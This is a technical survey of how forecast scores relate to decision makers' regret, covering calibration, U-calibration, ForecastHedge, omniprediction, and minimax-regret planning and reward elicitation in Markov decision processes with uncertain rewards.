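The theorem also doesn't cover a single user with a threshold, because that user's loss jumps when the forecast crosses the threshold. If the chance of rain in the guessing example is 50.5% instead of 55%, the excess log loss falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, but the regret falls only from 0.1 to 0.01. No constant multiple of the excess log loss could bound the regret in every such case, so a bound for individual users needs the square root.

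Both guarantees are useful only if the excess log loss is small. A forecaster who minimises log loss with a misspecified model may still have a large excess, and fitting the model another way could then serve a particular user better.

### When log loss is infinite

A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero has an infinite log loss if the event happens. Painsky and Wornell studied 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from three days in April 2016. Rain fell after 9% of them, including several that had put the chance of rain at 0%. They adjusted the forecasts with a logistic regression, which they had fitted by minimising log loss on data from January.

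| Forecast | Errors at a threshold of 35% | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.98% | 0.0676 | infinite |
| Adjusted | 9.01% | 0.0675 | 0.234 |

An infinite average gives no information about the rest of the record. A forecaster with one such mistake in 30,000 cases gets the same score as one with a thousand, and the bounds on regret no longer limit it. The users may have lost very little. If the true chance of rain was 0.1% when the service said 0%, the regret of a user with losses between 0 and 1 is at most 0.002. The infinite penalty comes from the enormous weight that the logarithmic score gives to hypothetical users with thresholds arbitrarily close to zero.

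A forecaster can avoid zeros by reporting, for example, 99.8% of the original probability plus 0.1%. The penalty for a single forecast then never exceeds 6.9, and the average log loss rises by only 0.002 or so at most. The guarantee for the adjusted Australian forecasts is still weak, however. Their log loss of 0.234 tells us only that the excess is probably no larger than 0.234, which limits the regret to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

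### Forecast skill and decision costs

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested whether two weather models with similar scores are equally useful for decisions. They compared the ensemble model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. For dates throughout 2021, each model produced sets of 50 possible futures, up to 15 days ahead. Raeth and Ludwig used the forecasts for Europe to simulate users who always take the action with the lowest expected loss.

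In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect a crop that dies below a critical temperature, which the study varied from −4 to 4 °C. Failing to protect the crop costs up to 10r, and protecting it needlessly costs up to 10(1 − r), where r lies between 0 and 1. The costs change gradually over the three degrees above the critical temperature. The heat task has the same structure, with critical temperatures from 30 to 38 °C. In the wind task, an operator promises to deliver a certain amount of power and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

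The two models had similar continuous ranked probability scores for temperature. This score integrates, over every z, the Brier score for the event that the temperature is at most z. It therefore weights all temperatures and all probability thresholds equally, whereas the grower cares about a few degrees and often a narrow range of probabilities.

The decision costs differed more. In the frost task at 15 days, the machine-learning model lowered costs by up to 15% for hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive ones. In the heat task at 10 days, it lowered costs by up to 9% at high critical temperatures. Raeth and Ludwig attribute the small differences in the wind task to its cost function, which is closer to the standard score because it involves decisions over the whole range of wind power and penalises errors similarly throughout.

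They also measured the gap between the cost a user expected and the cost that followed. The machine-learning model's gap ranged from 19% smaller to 15% larger in the frost task, and was up to 18% smaller in the heat task. A small gap does not always indicate a good decision. An operator who switches the turbines off pays a small fixed cost, so the gap is zero even if the wind turns out to be ideal.

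These percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of temperatures and costs, so a typical user would see a smaller difference. Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions and had to invent plausible ones. They also compared each model with a different record of the actual weather, which may account for part of the differences. A grower who knows the critical temperature and the cost of protection could avoid some of these problems by testing both models' past forecasts on that one decision, using readings from a thermometer in the field.

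## Forecasts that serve users with unknown losses

A forecaster with a good score can still serve some users badly, because every scoring rule gives more weight to some thresholds than to others. A weather service that does not know its users' losses can aim for forecasts that leave no user with much regret, whatever their losses. How hard this is depends on whether regret is measured against taking the same action every day, reinterpreting the forecasts, or following a rule based on other data.

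### Why users can trust a calibrated forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose that the event happens with frequency f on the days with a forecast of p. A user whose losses lie between 0 and 1 takes the action that would be best if the probability were p. The average loss of any action a over those days is

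ℓ(a, 0) + f × [ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)],

where ℓ(a, 1) is the loss if the event happens and ℓ(a, 0) the loss if it does not. The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so replacing f with p changes the average loss by at most |p − f|. By the same steps as in the additive bound for small errors in the loss, the user's average regret on these days is at most 2|p − f|. Adding up all the days gives

total regret ≤ 2 Σ nₚ |p − fₚ|,

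where nₚ is the number of days with a forecast of p and fₚ is the frequency of the event on those days. The sum is the calibration error. (Kleinberg and colleagues have a 4 in place of the 2 because they let losses run from −1 to 1.)

Perfect calibration also makes a user's average loss equal the loss that the forecasts led the user to expect, as Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*.

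Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note that a forecaster who always reports the long-run average is perfectly calibrated. If it rains on 30% of days, a café with a threshold of 45% that follows this forecast would never prepare for rain. It would have no regret by this measure, although a forecaster who looked at the clouds could have greatly reduced its losses.

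### A good Brier score is not enough

Suppose half of all days are busy. A forecaster gives only probabilities of 0% and 100%, and is right about 80% of busy days and 80% of quiet ones. The average Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. But a shop loses 1 by preparing needlessly and 9 by being unprepared for a busy day. If it prepares every day, its average loss is 0.5. If it follows the forecasts, it is unprepared for a busy day 10% of the time and prepares needlessly another 10%, so its average loss is 1.

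This example is adapted from Kleinberg and colleagues, with different stakes. Every user with a threshold below 20% or above 80% would do better to ignore the forecasts. The forecaster could fix this for all of them by reporting 20% and 80% instead of 0% and 100%. Switching to another bounded proper score would not solve the problem. For any such score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts that do as well as the base rate under that score but leave some user with regret that grows in proportion to the number of days.

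### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues describe the forecaster's problem as a repeated game. An adversary fixes the outcomes for all T days before the game begins. Each day the forecaster, who has seen only past outcomes, announces a probability and may choose it at random. The user takes the action that is best at that probability, and then both learn the outcome. The user's regret is its total loss minus the loss from taking the best single action in hindsight, which is the action that is best at the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is the largest regret for any user with losses between −1 and 1, or equivalently the largest regret over all proper scoring rules with that range.

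Nobody has to check infinitely many users, because every proper score is a mixture of the losses of users with a single threshold. The paper works with V-shaped scores, each of which is the loss of a user with a threshold v and stakes of 2. If v is below the base rate, the best single action is to act every day. A user who follows the forecasts does nothing when the forecast is below v, so

regret = 2(1 − v) × (events with forecasts below v) − 2v × (non-events with forecasts below v).

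A similar formula covers thresholds above the base rate. As with a Murphy diagram, a finite record needs only finitely many checks.

The largest V-shaped regret is at least half the U-calibration error. The proof uses G(q), the smallest expected penalty when the true probability is q. The slope of G is the difference between the penalties for the two outcomes, so it lies between −2 and 2 and can fall by at most 4 in total. For a V-shaped score, the slope falls by 2, all of it at v. Every score in the class is therefore a mixture of V-shaped scores with a total weight of at most 2, plus a straight line that does not affect regret.

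The U-calibration error can be close to zero even when the calibration error is huge. Suppose an event happens on each of the first 5,000 days and on none of the next 5,000, and the forecaster always reports the past average. The forecast stays at 100% for the first half and then falls gradually to 50%. Hardly any forecast is repeated in the second half, and the event never happens on those days, so the calibration error is about 3,500. Yet no user does noticeably worse than if they had taken the best single action every day. For example, a user with a threshold of 75% and stakes of 1 acts needlessly on about 1,667 days and loses 0.75 each time, for a total loss of about 1,250. If the user had never acted, they would have missed 5,000 events and lost 0.25 each time, also a total of 1,250.

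### How ForecastHedge works

Kleinberg and colleagues give a simple algorithm, ForecastHedge, that keeps the expected U-calibration error to the order of √T. It forecasts 50% on the first day. On every later day t it takes three steps:

1. Compute the average m of all past outcomes, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0.
2. Draw a forecast at random so that the probability of a forecast of at most v is 1/(1 + exp(−2(t − 1)(v − m)/√T)).
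3. Observe the outcome and add it to the record.

Suppose T is 10,000 and the event has happened on 30% of the first 1,000 days. The next forecast has a 12% chance of being below 20% and a 12% chance of being above 40%. If the rate is still 30% after 9,000 days, the next forecast has a 12% chance of being below 28.9% and a 12% chance of being above 31.1%.

The formula in step 2 comes from Hedge, a standard algorithm for an agent that knows its own loss. Hedge picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff the action would have earned so far, and its expected regret is of order √T. For a user with threshold v, Hedge would choose not to act with the probability in step 2. One random forecast therefore makes every threshold user behave as if it were running Hedge on its own loss, which bounds each user's expected regret separately. A further argument, using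 the independence of the daily draws, shows that the regret of the worst-off user is also of order √T on average.

No algorithm can achieve a better order than √T, even if it knows the loss. The forecasts must also be random, because an adversary who could work out each forecast in advance could make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A user with a threshold of 50% would then be wrong every day, while the best single action would be wrong on at most half the days.

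The regret is of the same order whether or not the forecaster knows the user's loss, but this does not guarantee good forecasts. ForecastHedge does not use observations of the clouds, and its forecasts settle around the base rate. A user who relies on it does about as well as with the best single action, which is a low standard for a weather service.

Calibration error is harder to control. When U-calibration appeared in 2023, the best known guarantee was still the order of T^(2/3), which Foster and Vohra achieved in 1998. Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that nobody can guarantee less than the order of T^0.528, so the best achievable rate is worse than √T. Over a million days, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000, T^0.528 is about 1,470, and √T is 1,000. In 2025, Gopalan and Hu still described the best achievable rate as an open question.

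### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, a forecaster can be calibrated for each outcome separately and still mislead users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with an example that we can read as a forecast of sun, rain or snow:

| Share of days | Forecast of sun | Forecast of rain | Forecast of snow | Actual weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | sun |
| 1/9 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | sun |
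| 2/9 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | rain |
| 1/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | rain |
| 2/9 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | snow |
| 1/9 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | snow |

When the forecast gives sun a probability of 2/3, it is sunny two times in three, and the probabilities in the other columns are equally accurate. Suppose a school can hold its sports day in a hall, with losses of 3, 0 and 1 in sun, rain and snow, or on a field, with losses of 1, 3 and 6. It chooses the field only when the forecast is 2/3 sun and 1/3 rain, and it always rains on those days. Using the hall every day would have reduced the school's average loss by ⅓.

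The reduction to threshold users also fails. For four or more outcomes, the same paper shows that no smooth family of scores with finitely many parameters can produce every bounded proper score by mixing. But a simple algorithm still keeps each user's expected regret low. With K possible outcomes, the forecaster adds a random whole number between 0 and √T to the past count of each outcome, and forecasts in proportion to the totals. If the forecaster could include today's outcome in the counts, the user would have almost no regret. The random numbers hide a difference of one in a count except with a probability of about K/√T, so leaving out today's outcome matters on only about K√T days in all. Each user's expected regret is therefore of order K√T. This is slightly weaker than the result for two outcomes, because it does not bound the regret of whichever user turns out to be worst off.

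For a shop that distinguishes 101 levels of demand, the bound on average regret takes about a million days, ignoring constants, to fall to a tenth of the range of losses. The stock problem avoids this delay because its loss is the sum of the losses from yes-or-no decisions, one for each unit. The forecaster can therefore run ForecastHedge separately for each event "demand reaches z units". If it uses the same random draw for every z, the forecasts never increase with z, and the shop can use them to choose its order for any b.

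Classical methods for full calibration with K outcomes guarantee a total error of order T^(K/(K+1)) over T rounds, so they need about ε^−(K+1) rounds to reach an average error of ε. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) report in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* that two papers from 2025 gave methods for which the number of rounds is polynomial in K for any fixed ε but grows exponentially as ε shrinks.

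### Reinterpreting the forecasts

The user who received the falling averages had no regret relative to the best single action. But they could have noticed that every forecast below 100% came before a day without the event. Swap regret measures such missed opportunities by comparing the user's loss with the loss from the best consistent reinterpretation of the forecasts, such as treating every 30% as 50%. Calibration decision loss, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, is the largest average swap regret of any user with losses between 0 and 1.

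The falling averages have an average squared error of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50% every day. Treating every forecast below 100% as 0% would have reduced this error to zero. The calibration decision loss is therefore at least 0.25, although the U-calibration error is close to zero.

Calibration decision loss is closely tied to calibration error. Write E for the average calibration error per day. The basic inequality limits the average swap regret to 2E. For a user with squared error, the swap regret is the average of (p − fₚ)², which is at least the square of the average of |p − fₚ|. Together these give

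E² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2E.

If E is 0.1, for example, the calibration decision loss is between 0.01 and 0.2. Hu and Wu used the fact that this loss can be much smaller than E to find forecasts whose total swap regret is of order √T for every user, apart from logarithmic factors. A forecaster can thus limit users' swap regret at nearly the same rate as their ordinary regret, without solving the harder problem of calibration error.

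Kleinberg and colleagues think swap regret matters mainly when the outcome is controlled by someone who cares about the user's action, such as an opponent in a game, who could exploit the user's habits. They see no obvious benefit to avoiding it when the outcome is the weather. The example of the falling averages partly supports this view, since always forecasting 50% would remove the swap regret without reducing anyone's loss. But a user who can study past forecasts would much prefer the falling averages to a constant 50%.

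### Estimating calibration decision loss from samples

A buyer of forecasts may want to estimate the calibration decision loss from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the obvious estimate fails. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between ⅓ and ⅔. Every forecast in a finite sample is different, so someone with hindsight can replace each one with the outcome that followed it. This seems to reduce squared error by about 0.24 per forecast, however large the sample, although the true swap regret is zero.

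Gopalan and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only some reinterpretations. The necessary sample size then depends on the VC dimension d, the largest number of forecasts that the allowed reinterpretations can divide between above and below 50% in every possible way. About d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, and any method needs at least on the order of √d cases. If reinterpretations must preserve the order of the forecasts, d is 1. If they may be any function that never changes faster than the forecast itself, d is infinite and no finite sample is large enough, because such a function can oscillate across 50% any number of times.

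Order-preserving reinterpretations of forecasts seem able to detect overconfidence, despite an objection by Bairaktari and colleagues, since replacing 0% and 100% with 20% and 80% preserves the order. But such reinterpretations do not detect forecasts that are in the wrong order, as when the event happens more often after a forecast of 30% than after a forecast of 60%.

Their own solution allows every reinterpretation but has the user round each forecast at random to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m, so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average, and act on the rounded value. Many cases then share each rounded value, so one can estimate from a sample how often the event follows it. The new measure uses the m that balances the rounding error, 1/m, against the loss that remains after rounding. If the measure is at most α, a user who rounds with this m has an average swap regret of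 at most 4α.

With n cases, the new measure's sampling error is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−1/3) for older measures that group forecasts into bins. The paper proves that no measure with the same guarantee can achieve a smaller order of error than 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic factors offset the improvement over binned measures until n reaches tens of millions, but in the paper's experiments the new measure already varied least from sample to sample in most settings.

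### Keeping another forecaster's knowledge

A forecaster can become calibrated by discarding information, so it is worth seeking calibration that preserves it. Every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, which is the penalty that would remain if each forecast equalled the actual frequency on the days the forecaster made it. Foster and Hart coined "calibeating" for achieving a total score as good as a reference forecaster's refinement part. Their original results concerned the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines whether they extend to all bounded proper scores.

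A small calibration part under the Brier score implies a small one under every bounded proper score, but calibeating under the Brier score does not guarantee calibeating under other proper scores. In one example, the reference forecasts 20% on five days and 80% on the other five. A rival forecasts 50% on six days, 0% on two and 100% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the rival calibeats the reference with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.16. But a user with a threshold of 50% makes two mistakes with the reference and three with the rival. The rival has also wasted information, since the event never happened on the three days when the reference forecast 20% and the rival forecast 50%. A user who saw both forecasts could have acted correctly on all ten days.

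The remedy is complete calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to be accurate for every combination of a reference forecast and a new one. The forecaster can achieve this by keeping a separate record for each of the reference's probabilities and running a calibration procedure on each record. Foster and Hart prove that forecasts satisfy complete calibeating if and only if every user with bounded losses has no swap regret when acting on them and would not gain from also seeing the reference.

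Dividing the record this way makes the bound on regret shrink slowly. If both forecasters use the eleven probabilities 0%, 10%, ..., 100%, the paper's bound on the average regret of a user with stakes of 1 is about 0.5 after 10,000 days and 0.09 after a million. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the weather, so regret may be much lower in ordinary weather.

A faster method reports how often the event has followed the same reference forecast in the past. It calibeats under every score that changes smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail a user with a single threshold. Suppose the reference never changes and the event happens every second day, starting with a day without it. The past average is then 50% before each day without the event and below 50% before each day with it, so a user who acts at 50% or above is wrong every day.

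### Omniprediction

A forecaster usually has data on each case, such as the temperature and air pressure. Omniprediction is the problem of building a single predictor from past cases that serves every loss in a class. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, study it for yes-or-no outcomes and all bounded losses. A user with loss ℓ converts each predicted probability into the action with the lowest expected loss at that probability. For every loss, the resulting average loss must be at most ε above that of the best competing rule for that loss. The analyst chooses the set of competing rules in advance, for example all rules that compare the air pressure with some cut-off. The best cut-off can differ between users, and the predictor must meet the requirement for all of them without using any user's loss.

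Without a limit on the competing rules, the predictor would have to learn the true probability in every case. If we know only that this probability varies smoothly with k measurements, the error from n cases can be on the order of n^(−1/(k+2)). With ten measurements, reducing the error to 0.1 could take about 10¹² cases, ignoring constants.

The paper that introduced omniprediction in 2022 derived it from multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated if its errors average out at each predicted probability even after the analyst reweights the cases by any function in some set, for example to count only coastal towns. To see why this is enough, imagine a second world with the same cases, in which chance decides each outcome afresh with the predicted probability p. Then

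loss of acting on p, real world
≈ loss of acting on p, imagined world
≤ loss of a competing rule, imagined world
≈ loss of the competing rule, real world.

The inequality holds because p is exactly right in the imagined world. For the other two steps, let Y be 1 if the event really happens and 0 if it does not. The gap between an action's average losses in the two worlds is the average of

(Y − p) × [ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0)].

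If a depends only on p, calibration makes this average small. If a comes from a competing rule, the average is small as long as the predictor's errors are uncorrelated with the bracket, a condition called multiaccuracy. The omniprediction error is therefore at most the calibration error plus the multiaccuracy error, and multicalibration controls both.

Omniprediction does not require multicalibration. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that no method can guarantee both calibration and multiaccuracy with an error below the order of n^(−2/5), even with a single very simple weighting function. The two conditions conflict because checking calibration requires many cases with the same prediction, whereas multiaccuracy requires predictions that vary in detail with the data. Omniprediction is possible with an error of order √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the competing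 rules. An error of 0.01 with simple rules therefore takes about 10,000 cases instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. This rate is also the best possible for the single loss that counts wrong guesses, so serving every bounded loss at once increases the error by at most logarithmic factors.

Okoroafor and colleagues reached this rate in 2025 with a game in which one player looks for the loss on which the current predictor does worst and the other improves the predictor. The resulting predictor is complicated and makes random choices. Gibbs and Tibshirani use the mixture of threshold users to build a predictor that has no randomness and reaches the same rate. In their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts, both approaches did better than methods that aim for multicalibration.

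The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, an omnipredictor in use since the 1950s, sorts past forecasts by size and finds how often the event followed each one. Whenever the event followed a forecast less often than the next lower one, the algorithm merges the two and uses their joint frequency. For example, if forecasts of 30% and 40% were equally common, and the event followed them 50% and 30% of the time respectively, both become 40%. This correction minimises squared error among all corrections that preserve the forecasts' order. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it is also nearly optimal among those corrections for every bounded proper score.

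With k possible outcomes, the method of Hu and colleagues needs about k × (1/ε)^(k+1) cases to compete with linear rules. The best earlier bound, which covered only finitely many competing rules, was about (1/ε)^(4k+2). For three outcomes and an error ε of 0.1, the number falls from 10¹⁴ to about 30,000, ignoring constants, but for ten outcomes the new bound is still about 10¹². The method relies on calibration and multiaccuracy, and an existing lower bound shows that any such method needs a number of cases exponential in k. For two outcomes, methods that avoid full calibration are faster, and the same may be true for more outcomes.

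### What the user's loss must be like

All these guarantees assume that the user knows its loss when it acts. Suppose a shop loses 1 by preparing needlessly but does not know whether it loses 1 or 9 by missing a busy day. Its threshold for preparing is then either 50% or 10%, so even a perfect forecast of 30% does not tell it whether to prepare. The shop can average the two losses, which gives a threshold of 17%. The average is a bounded loss, so the guarantees limit the regret under it, but not the regret under the true loss. If the shop actually loses 1 by missing a busy day, preparing at 30% has an expected regret of 0.4, and better forecasts cannot remove this regret if the shop never learns its loss.

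The user's action must also not affect the outcome. Suppose a traffic service forecasts a 10% chance of a jam on the coast road, and this is accurate given how drivers respond to the forecast. A single driver can rely on it, but an authority that sends every car down the coast road cannot, because its decision changes the chance of a jam. Regret in these results compares different actions against the same outcomes, so it does not account for the authority's effect on them. The forecaster would have to give a separate probability for each action, just as a doctor needs the chance of recovery under each treatment. Such forecasts are harder to check because each patient's outcome is observed under only one treatment.

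Finally, the loss must be a bounded function of the outcome that the forecaster predicts. The guarantees weaken as the range of the losses grows, just as the bound from log loss does, so they don't cover a user whose losses are unlimited. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) also assumes that a user's expected utility is linear in the forecast. This holds for any user if the forecast gives the probability of every relevant outcome, but not for a shop that receives only a forecast of mean demand. Forecasting every probability takes a lot of data, because the amount needed to calibrate an existing forecaster without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the forecast.

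A weaker condition, decision calibration, requires only that forecasts be right on average over the cases in which they lead a given user to a given action. Kiyani and colleagues show that acting on such forecasts is still the best policy in the worst case. With linear utility, a user who acts on them gets the same expected utility in every world that fits the condition. The forecasts are exactly right in one of those worlds, and no other policy does better there, so no other policy can have a better worst case. To satisfy the condition, however, the forecaster must know which forecasts lead to which actions, which requires knowing the user's loss. It can satisfy the condition for many users at once, but only if their losses have been specified.

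## Planning with an uncertain reward

An agent's actions often change the situations it will face later. When they do, it has to choose a whole plan, and one uncertain number in its reward can affect every step. Suppose a museum robot can guide visitors or clean floors. Its owner knows how the robot moves around the building, but not how much a tour is worth compared with a clean floor.

### Value is linear in the reward

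The standard model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

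Let f(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. Each of these visits earns r(s, a), so

value = Σ r(s, a) f(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The visit counts f depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward. An agent that knows its environment can therefore work out f exactly, and the value of each policy is a linear function of the unknown rewards.

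The possible visit counts are the nonnegative solutions of one linear equation for each state s′:

Σₐ f(s′, a) = α(s′) + γ Σ f(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

α(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. When the reward is known, finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, as *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2011) explains. The average of two policies' visit counts also satisfies the equations, so some policy produces it. An agent can therefore mix two policies either by tossing a coin at the start to choose one or by randomising its actions along the way, and the expected reward is the same.

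The reward is often a weighted sum of a few features, such as tours given and floors cleaned. A policy's value is then the sum of its expected feature totals with the same weights, and the agent needs to know only the weights.

### Three policies and one unknown weight

Suppose the robot can follow one of three policies. Under policy A it gives 10 tours and cleans no floors, under B it cleans 10 floors and gives no tours, and under C it does 6 of each because it can clean on its way back from a tour. A tour is worth w and a clean floor is worth 1 − w. The owner knows only that w is between 0.2 and 0.9.

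| Policy | Tours, floors | Value | Regret if w = 0.2 | Regret if w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 10w | 6 | 0 |
| B | 0, 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 | 8 |
| C | 6, 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The best achievable value is the highest of three straight lines, so each policy's regret is convex in w and is largest at one end of the range. The best single policy is C, with a maximum regret of 3.

The robot can do slightly better by playing A with probability p and C otherwise. Its expected regret is then 2 + 4p if w = 0.2 and 3 − 3p if w = 0.9. These are equal when p = 1/7, which lowers the largest expected regret to 18/7, or about 2.6. No other mixture improves on this, because if w = 0.9 has probability 4/7 and w = 0.2 has probability 3/7, A and C both have an expected regret of 18/7 and B has a higher one.

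Asking the owner one question can help much more than randomising. If the robot asks whether w exceeds 0.55, the midpoint of the range, and the owner says yes, it can choose A with a regret of at most 0.5. If the owner says no, it can choose B with a regret of at most 1.5. C was the best single policy before the question, but it is not the best after either answer. Asking whether w exceeds 0.5 instead would limit the regret to 1 with either answer.

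### Computing the minimax-regret policy

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend this reasoning to problems with many states. They assume that the agent knows a set of linear constraints on the rewards, such as an upper and a lower bound on each r(s, a). With r, f and g as lists of numbers, the agent chooses its visit counts f to minimise

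max over g and r of (r·g − r·f),

where g is a rival policy and r is any reward that meets the constraints. They adapt the method that Boutilier and colleagues used to choose products, which alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rivals, each paired with a reward.
2. Search all policies and rewards for the pair that gives this policy the most regret, and add it to the list.

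Step 1 is a linear program and takes little time. Step 2 is much harder because its objective multiplies two unknowns, the rival policy and the reward. Regan and Boutilier turn Step 2 into an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Methods that maximise worst-case value can often work through the problem one time step at a time. Doing this for regret would let the adversary choose a different reward function at each time step, although the true one stays the same throughout.

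Allowing the yes-or-no variables to take fractional values makes step 2 much faster. The step still finds a reward the agent considers possible, so that reward gives a valid lower bound on the policy's maximum regret. In random problems, the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

For a short list of candidate rewards, one linear program could find the smallest δ such that some policy is within δ of the best value under every reward on the list. But upper and lower bounds on 50 rewards define a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, and the worst case could be at any of them. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) credits Xu and Mannor (2009) with proving that the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every instance probably doesn't exist.

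The 2010 paper speeds up the search by listing in advance every policy that is optimal for some possible reward, since the worst rival must be one of these. The length of the list depends mainly on how many parts of the reward are uncertain. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of policies only from 3.5 to 11. With 64 states, increasing the number of attributes from one to four raised the average from 2 to 6,116, and finding them all took about 22 hours on average. Oh and Kim find the same policies faster. Each policy is optimal for a flat-sided region of possible rewards, and their algorithm crosses each side to find the policy for the neighbouring region. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies.

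A partial list of policies is often enough. In problems with 256 states and three attributes, the first 500 policies brought the error in minimax regret below 2%. Suppose that, for every possible reward, the best policy on the partial list comes within ε of the best achievable value. Regan and Boutilier prove that the chosen policy's maximum regret is then at most 2ε above the minimum. The bound can be tightened to ε, because leaving out rival policies can lower a policy's calculated regret by at most ε and can never raise it. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier add and remove policies while the user is still answering questions, because the full list is generally too long.

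### Asking about the reward

An agent can learn where its actions lead by watching what happens, but it usually can't observe how good the result is for its user. Regan and Boutilier therefore let the agent ask the user whether the reward r(s, a) is at least some number b, which they set to the middle of the range of values still possible. The user can answer by comparing an outcome with a gamble instead of naming a number.

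One study compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest range of remaining possible values. The second multiplies the width of each reward's range by the number of times the current policy or its strongest alternative visits the corresponding state and action, then picks the reward with the largest product, because a reward that neither policy collects cannot affect the regret between them.

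The test used 20 random problems with a discount factor of 0.95. Each had 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. Simulated users answered every question correctly. With visit-weighted questions, the agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and could prove its policy optimal after fewer than 100. It asked nothing about most of the rewards and up to eight questions about a few. At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range instead left 15.6% of the width but reduced regret more slowly.

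Regan and Boutilier also tested an agent that maximised its worst-case value and chose its questions accordingly. After the first few questions, the minimax-regret agent had a better worst-case value, although this was not its objective. Its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

A more realistic problem involved two servers sharing three units of computing resource. It had 900 combinations of state and action, and finding a server's gain from an allocation required demanding simulation. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The questions covered 12% of the combinations on average, compared with 68% when the agent maximised worst-case value.

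These questions may be harder for people than for simulated users. A museum owner might call a corridor valuable because it leads to a popular gallery, and the robot would then count the gallery's value twice. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that users can confuse immediate reward with long-term value, and suggest asking them to compare whole policies or summaries of what each would achieve. The museum owner could more easily compare a policy that gives 10 tours with one that gives 6 tours and leaves 6 floors clean.

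### Preparing several policies in advance

Sometimes the agent learns the reward just before it acts, but must prepare its policies earlier because staff need to approve or practise them. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose k policies so that the best of them has low regret whichever model is true. The candidate models can differ in rewards, transition probabilities or both.

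If the museum can prepare only one policy, it should prepare C, whose largest regret is 3. If it can prepare two, it should prepare A and B, which lowers the largest regret to 1, at w = 0.5. Keeping C and adding A would leave a largest regret of 2, so the museum can't find the best pair by adding to the best single policy.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for a single deterministic policy. Their algorithm searches over ways to group the models and over policies for each group. In all their benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, and in two benchmarks it eliminated regret. One benchmark, on machine maintenance, had an uncertain reward because the costs of labour and materials were uncertain. These results apply only if someone identifies the true model before the agent starts, because having several policies doesn't help in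 choosing between them.

### Learning from an expert

An agent that can't ask questions may be able to watch someone who knows the reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights w whose length is at most 1. Let μ be the agent's expected feature totals and μₑ the expert's. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

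|w·μ − w·μₑ| ≤ |w| × |μ − μₑ|.

If the agent's feature totals are within ε of the expert's, its value is within ε of the expert's under every possible w, so the agent doesn't need to find out which w is correct.

Their algorithm looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature totals within ε of the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, not the number of states.

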